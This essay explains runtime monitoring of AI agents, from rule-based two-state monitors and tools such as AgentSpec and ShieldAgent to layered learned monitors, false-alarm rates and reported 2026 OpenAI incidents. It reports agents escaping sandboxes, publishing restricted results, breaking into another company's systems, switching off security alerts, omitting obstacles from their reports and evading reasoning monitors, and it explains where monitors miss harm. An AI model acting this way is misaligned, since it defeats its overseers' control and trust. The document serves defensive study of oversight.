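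Some requirements apply to whole sets of runs rather than to single runs. Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. Suppose an assistant has read a confidential file about whether a factory will close. When an employee asks about the next staff meeting, the assistant suggests Tuesday if the factory will close and Wednesday if it won't. Both replies look ordinary. The leak is the difference between the two runs, and only one of them takes place. Besides the absence of leaks, Clarkson and Schneider's examples include a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which a single slow run does not necessarily violate.

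They also describe a program that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that accepts every run of the first will accept every run of the second, even though the second always reveals the secret.

Engineers could run the assistant twice with different secrets and compare the replies. This is a test rather than a monitor, and a language model's replies vary between runs even when the secret is the same. Engineers could also enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak, such as sending no messages after reading a confidential file, but the monitor would then stop harmless messages too. At the extreme, as Schneider notes, a policy that permits no runs at all satisfies every safety requirement.

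### A monitor with two states

"No message after a file has been read" is Schneider's own example. The monitor for this policy needs only two states. It starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the agent reads a file, and from then on refuses to let the agent send anything. Here it is with an invented run:

| Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
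| Send an email | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| Read a file | No file read | Allow | File read |
| Search the web | File read | Allow | File read |
| Send an email | File read | Stop the agent | – |

An agent with 50 tools that takes ten steps can use them in $50^{10}$ different sequences, or about $10^{17}$, even ignoring the inputs to each tool. A computer that checked a million sequences every second would need about 3,100 years to check them all. If one tool reads files and another sends messages, about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ of the sequences contain a message sent after a file has been read. The two-state monitor rejects exactly these sequences. The number of sequences is therefore not a problem when engineers can express the danger as a short rule, because the monitor doesn't need to list the sequences or have earlier examples of them.

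Several monitors can also run side by side, each enforcing its own policy, and together they enforce all the policies. A few policies would need unlimited memory, such as one requiring a value to equal the sum of all the values before it, but Schneider expected practical policies to need only a modest amount.

The third line of the table shows how the two-state monitor may fail to keep the file private even though it enforces its rule perfectly in this run. The monitor allowed a web search, which is also a way to send information because it transmits the query to somebody else's computer. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send messages, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all.

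### Rules for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) is a small programming language for rules of this kind. Each rule has three parts:

- A trigger, such as an agent's attempt to make a payment.
- A predicate, which is a condition that is either true or false, such as whether the amount is above $500.
- An enforcement, such as asking the user to confirm.

When the agent proposes a payment of $800, the trigger matches, the predicate is true, and the payment waits for the user's answer. *AgentSpec* implements the same format for agents that execute code, for embodied agents such as household robots, and for self-driving cars, and evaluates it on three datasets.

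The guarantee depends on what the rule measures and how the monitor enforces it. An agent that makes ten payments of $400 never triggers a $500 limit on single payments, although it spends $4,000. To limit the total, the monitor has to keep a running sum. Blocking a payment guarantees that it does not happen, while asking the user guarantees only that the user had a chance to refuse. *AgentSpec* also lets a rule make the agent examine its own conduct, which may prevent some mistakes but leaves the decision to the agent the rule was meant to constrain.

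Many useful conditions are harder to evaluate than the size of a payment. A company may forbid its agent to share private information with outsiders, and somebody or something has to judge whether a paragraph is private. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a language model for this. It organises written policies into groups of rules according to the action they concern, and checks a proposed action in these steps:

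1. It collects the rules and predicates that apply to the action.
2. It looks up similar checks that succeeded in the past.
3. With these as examples, it writes a step-by-step plan for the new check.
4. It carries out the plan with a set of tools and marks each predicate as true or false.
5. It combines these values with the rules, which carry different weights, to estimate how likely the action is to be safe.

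To test it, the developers built a benchmark of 3,110 examples. For the safe runs, they recorded a web agent following instructions while complying with all the policies. In the unsafe runs, they labelled every violation with the policies it broke. These labels let testers check whether a monitor found the right violation, which is more informative than checking only whether it raised an alarm.

The verdict therefore depends on a probability, and its inputs come from a learned model. If the model judges each of five predicates correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, all five are right only 90% of the time. Even a formal rule of this type has a miss rate, like any detector.

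The check itself can also have bugs, which *VeriGuard* (2025) addresses through verified code generation. Schneider describes an older, related idea called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy, and a computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is correct, the program needs no monitor for that policy. A proof about a check's code could rule out, for example, that the check confuses dollars with cents, but it could not show that $500 was a sensible limit or that payments were the right thing to worry about.

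### What every such guarantee assumes

A rule-based monitor can give a real guarantee, in the sense that a forbidden action will not happen in any run, familiar or not. The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- Every action that could cause the harm passes through the monitored channel, where the monitor can stop it.
- The rule names the harm, in all the forms it can take.
- The record that the monitor reads is accurate and complete.

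Schneider adds that the monitored system must not be able to change the monitor. For ordinary software, engineers can ensure this by storing the monitor's state where the program has no permission to write. This is harder for agents whose job includes administering computers, since they may need broad permissions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat service, and it took this to include monitoring notifications. The effect on the monitor was the same as if the agent had a hostile plan, though it apparently had none.

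The accuracy of the record depends on who writes it. A monitor can usually rely on the operating system's log of each file the agent opens, but if it reads the agent's own summary, the guarantee depends on the agent's honesty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for two OpenAI models, quotes the company's finding that these models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A rule such as "stop if the agent reports a failed check" would miss those cases.

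Naming the harm is probably the hardest of the three conditions to meet for a general-purpose agent. Engineers can check a list of channels and protect a log, but a complete list of harms would be a specification of normal behaviour, which nobody has for an open-ended task.

### Monitors that learn what to flag

A learned monitor is a classifier or language model that scores how suspicious an agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activations are. It can flag conduct that nobody thought to write a rule against, but unlike a rule, it gives no guarantee about any particular action.

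OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind, which starts with the layer that is least expensive to run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the details. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, screen the traffic and accept some false alarms in order to miss little. A second model then checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that in sensitive cases, another automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network records before a person is alerted. This comparison is valuable because the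 network records do not depend on what the agent wrote.

OpenAI also passes a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag to the reviewing model in the second layer, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misbehaviour. If the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour completely, each instance has a 5% chance of being sampled. It would have to happen 59 times for the chance of sampling at least one instance to reach 95%, and the reviewing model would still have to recognise it. Sampling can therefore reveal misbehaviour that happens often, but it is unlikely to catch a single disastrous action. For its most sensitive traffic, OpenAI skips the probes and has the reviewing model check everything.

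The reviewing model gets the same context that the agent had when it acted. This helps it interpret the action, but a document that misled the agent might mislead the reviewer too. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles from a French industrial programme, including that a monitor should not share a dangerous cause of failure with the system it monitors. Two language models trained on similar text may not satisfy this principle, and finding out would take a good deal of testing.

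### False alarms add up over a long run

Learned monitors have error rates, and long runs multiply the opportunities for error. If a monitor wrongly flags a share $q$ of harmless actions, independently of each other, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of $n$ harmless actions is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 1,000, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The same calculation applies to the 1,000 tokens of a prompt, but with an agent, an alarm may interrupt hours of work.

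| False alarms per action | Harmless runs flagged: 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To flag at most 5% of harmless 1,000-action runs, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per action. Raising the threshold would achieve this but would also cause more misses.

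One reason to build a monitor in layers is that a second stage can filter out false alarms from the first. Suppose a reviewer dismisses 99% of them. The false alarm rate per action falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and only 1% of harmless runs of 1,000 actions are interrupted. But the reviewer will sometimes dismiss a real alarm. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful actions and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the two stages together catch 85.5%.

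### Windows and sequences

Another way to reduce false alarms is to judge several actions together. A windowed monitor might raise an alarm only when it has flagged at least three of the last ten actions. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, the probability of three or more false flags in a given window is about

$$\binom{10}{3} \times 0.001^3 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}.$$

A run of 1,000 actions contains 991 such windows, so at most about 0.012% of harmless runs would raise an alarm, compared with 63% before. In practice the improvement would be smaller because false flags tend to cluster. For example, an agent whose legitimate task is to test a company's security will look suspicious at nearly every step. This type of window also cannot raise an alarm over a single harmful action, however obvious.

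Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks on three time scales. A check on the present moment catches an output outside its permitted range. A window over the recent past catches patterns that can't be seen in any single value, such as an output that starts to oscillate. A forecast of the near future catches a trend that will soon take the output out of range. They argue that in a well-designed industrial system one wrong output rarely causes an accident, because there are other safeguards, while an error that persists may coincide with a second failure. This is plausible for an aircraft with redundant controls, but an agent that can delete a database with one command has no such safeguards unless somebody adds them.

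Their results so far cover only checks on the present moment. In a Renault factory, a classifier judges photographs of welds, and the monitor flags those that are too dark, too bright or too blurred. An independent French testing body tried the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the clearly disturbed images, depending on the type of disturbance, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. The evaluation did not count how many of the classifier's errors in judging welds the monitor caught.

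For agents, the equivalent of a window is the trajectory, everything the agent has done on a task so far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checks on single actions are no longer enough for models that work alone for hours or days, because each step can be acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A monitor should therefore also assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

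A two-state rule covers all $10^{17}$ possible sequences of ten steps because engineers have defined the harm. A learned monitor has to generalise from examples, and a million recorded runs contain at most one in 100 billion of those sequences. A good monitor may still recognise a bad plan from its general outline, but its miss rate on new plans may differ from its miss rate on known ones.

### What happens after an alarm

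An alarm prevents harm only if the system then responds safely. In Kaakai and Raffi's design, a controller receives the AI system's output and the monitor's verdict, and uses application-specific rules to compute a "safe output". Renault's human inspectors can label a weld as "unknown", which triggers a closer technical examination. The same label would be a natural safe output for a disturbed photograph. The extra examination takes some time, but it prevents a doubtful weld from passing because of a bad picture.

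Most fallbacks carry some risk. A robotaxi that stops can block a fire engine, and an agent that stops halfway through a payroll leaves some employees unpaid. The fallback has to be safe in whatever state the system is in when the monitor raises an alarm, and it has to act in time. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI reviews its most sensitive traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and it is moving towards intervals of at most 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes, so reviews that far apart can limit harm that builds up slowly but cannot prevent a single irreversible action.

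Engineers can divide actions by whether someone can undo them. The agent might edit a copy of the files, with changes reaching the originals only after a review. The fallback is then to discard the copy. Emails and payments need a check before the agent sends them, since nobody can recall them.

A monitor can also enforce more requirements if it can hold actions back. Computer scientists have proved that monitors that can suppress or insert actions, instead of only stopping the system, can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. Suppose an agent must never pay a supplier who doesn't deliver. If the monitor can only allow the payment or stop the agent, it has to do so before anyone knows whether the supplier will deliver. Holding the payment until delivery is confirmed enforces the requirement, provided that the confirmation is accurate and the supplier accepts the delay.

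When the safest response is unclear, the monitor can refer the decision to a person. OpenAI's trajectory monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. False alarms do little harm under this arrangement as long as there are few of them. A user who has approved fifty harmless interruptions may not read the next one carefully, so the false alarm rate also affects how many real dangers get through.

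### What monitors caught and missed in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 reports show how well these conditions hold in practice. OpenAI built both the agents and the monitors, and the reports contain few error rates, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

The July report concerns a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way around the limits of its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and then published a result it had been told to post only internally. Persistence makes at least one miss more likely, just as long runs make at least one false alarm more likely. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%.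 A safeguard that testers tried only a few times may look much stronger than it will be against a persistent agent.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added the trajectory monitor and other safeguards, and replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but a timeout can't be relied on to stop such commands, and a stricter reviewer might have judged the miss serious. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is encouraging but covers only a short period of limited use.

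Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. More accurate monitors would not have helped, because the actions did not pass through a monitored channel. OpenAI has since extended the monitors to all reinforcement learning runs, all evaluations and all environments with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

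When OpenAI replayed the recorded incident with the new system, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. As Diario TI points out, this is the company's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of incident.

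A case from September is stronger evidence because it happened during a live training run, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training continued. The monitor worked and probably prevented a worse outcome, but by the time of the alert the model had already violated a safety property, the requirement that it never reach the internet. Only a barrier that blocks the connection can enforce such a requirement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly combines monitoring with sandboxes, blocking safeguards and work on the models' alignment.

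OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next. It therefore uses auditing agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and checks whether its safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. These audits can find gaps that ordinary traffic would not reveal for months. OpenAI also says that exhaustive testing is impossible, so an audit that finds nothing, like any other clean record, does not rule out misbehaviour.

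The evidence on monitoring written reasoning is less encouraging. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it may discover a plan before the agent carries it out. But in the system card quoted by *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The commentary predicts that monitoring the reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, though it acknowledges that monitors which read both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

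A rule that blocks payments above $500 works equally well whether or not the agent's reasoning is legible. Learned monitors depend much more on legible reasoning, and developers can accidentally make them less reliable. If developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the behaviour. OpenAI treats monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade as a design problem of its own. It is difficult because an agent that had learned to hide its behaviour would produce fewer alarms, as would an agent that had learned to behave well.
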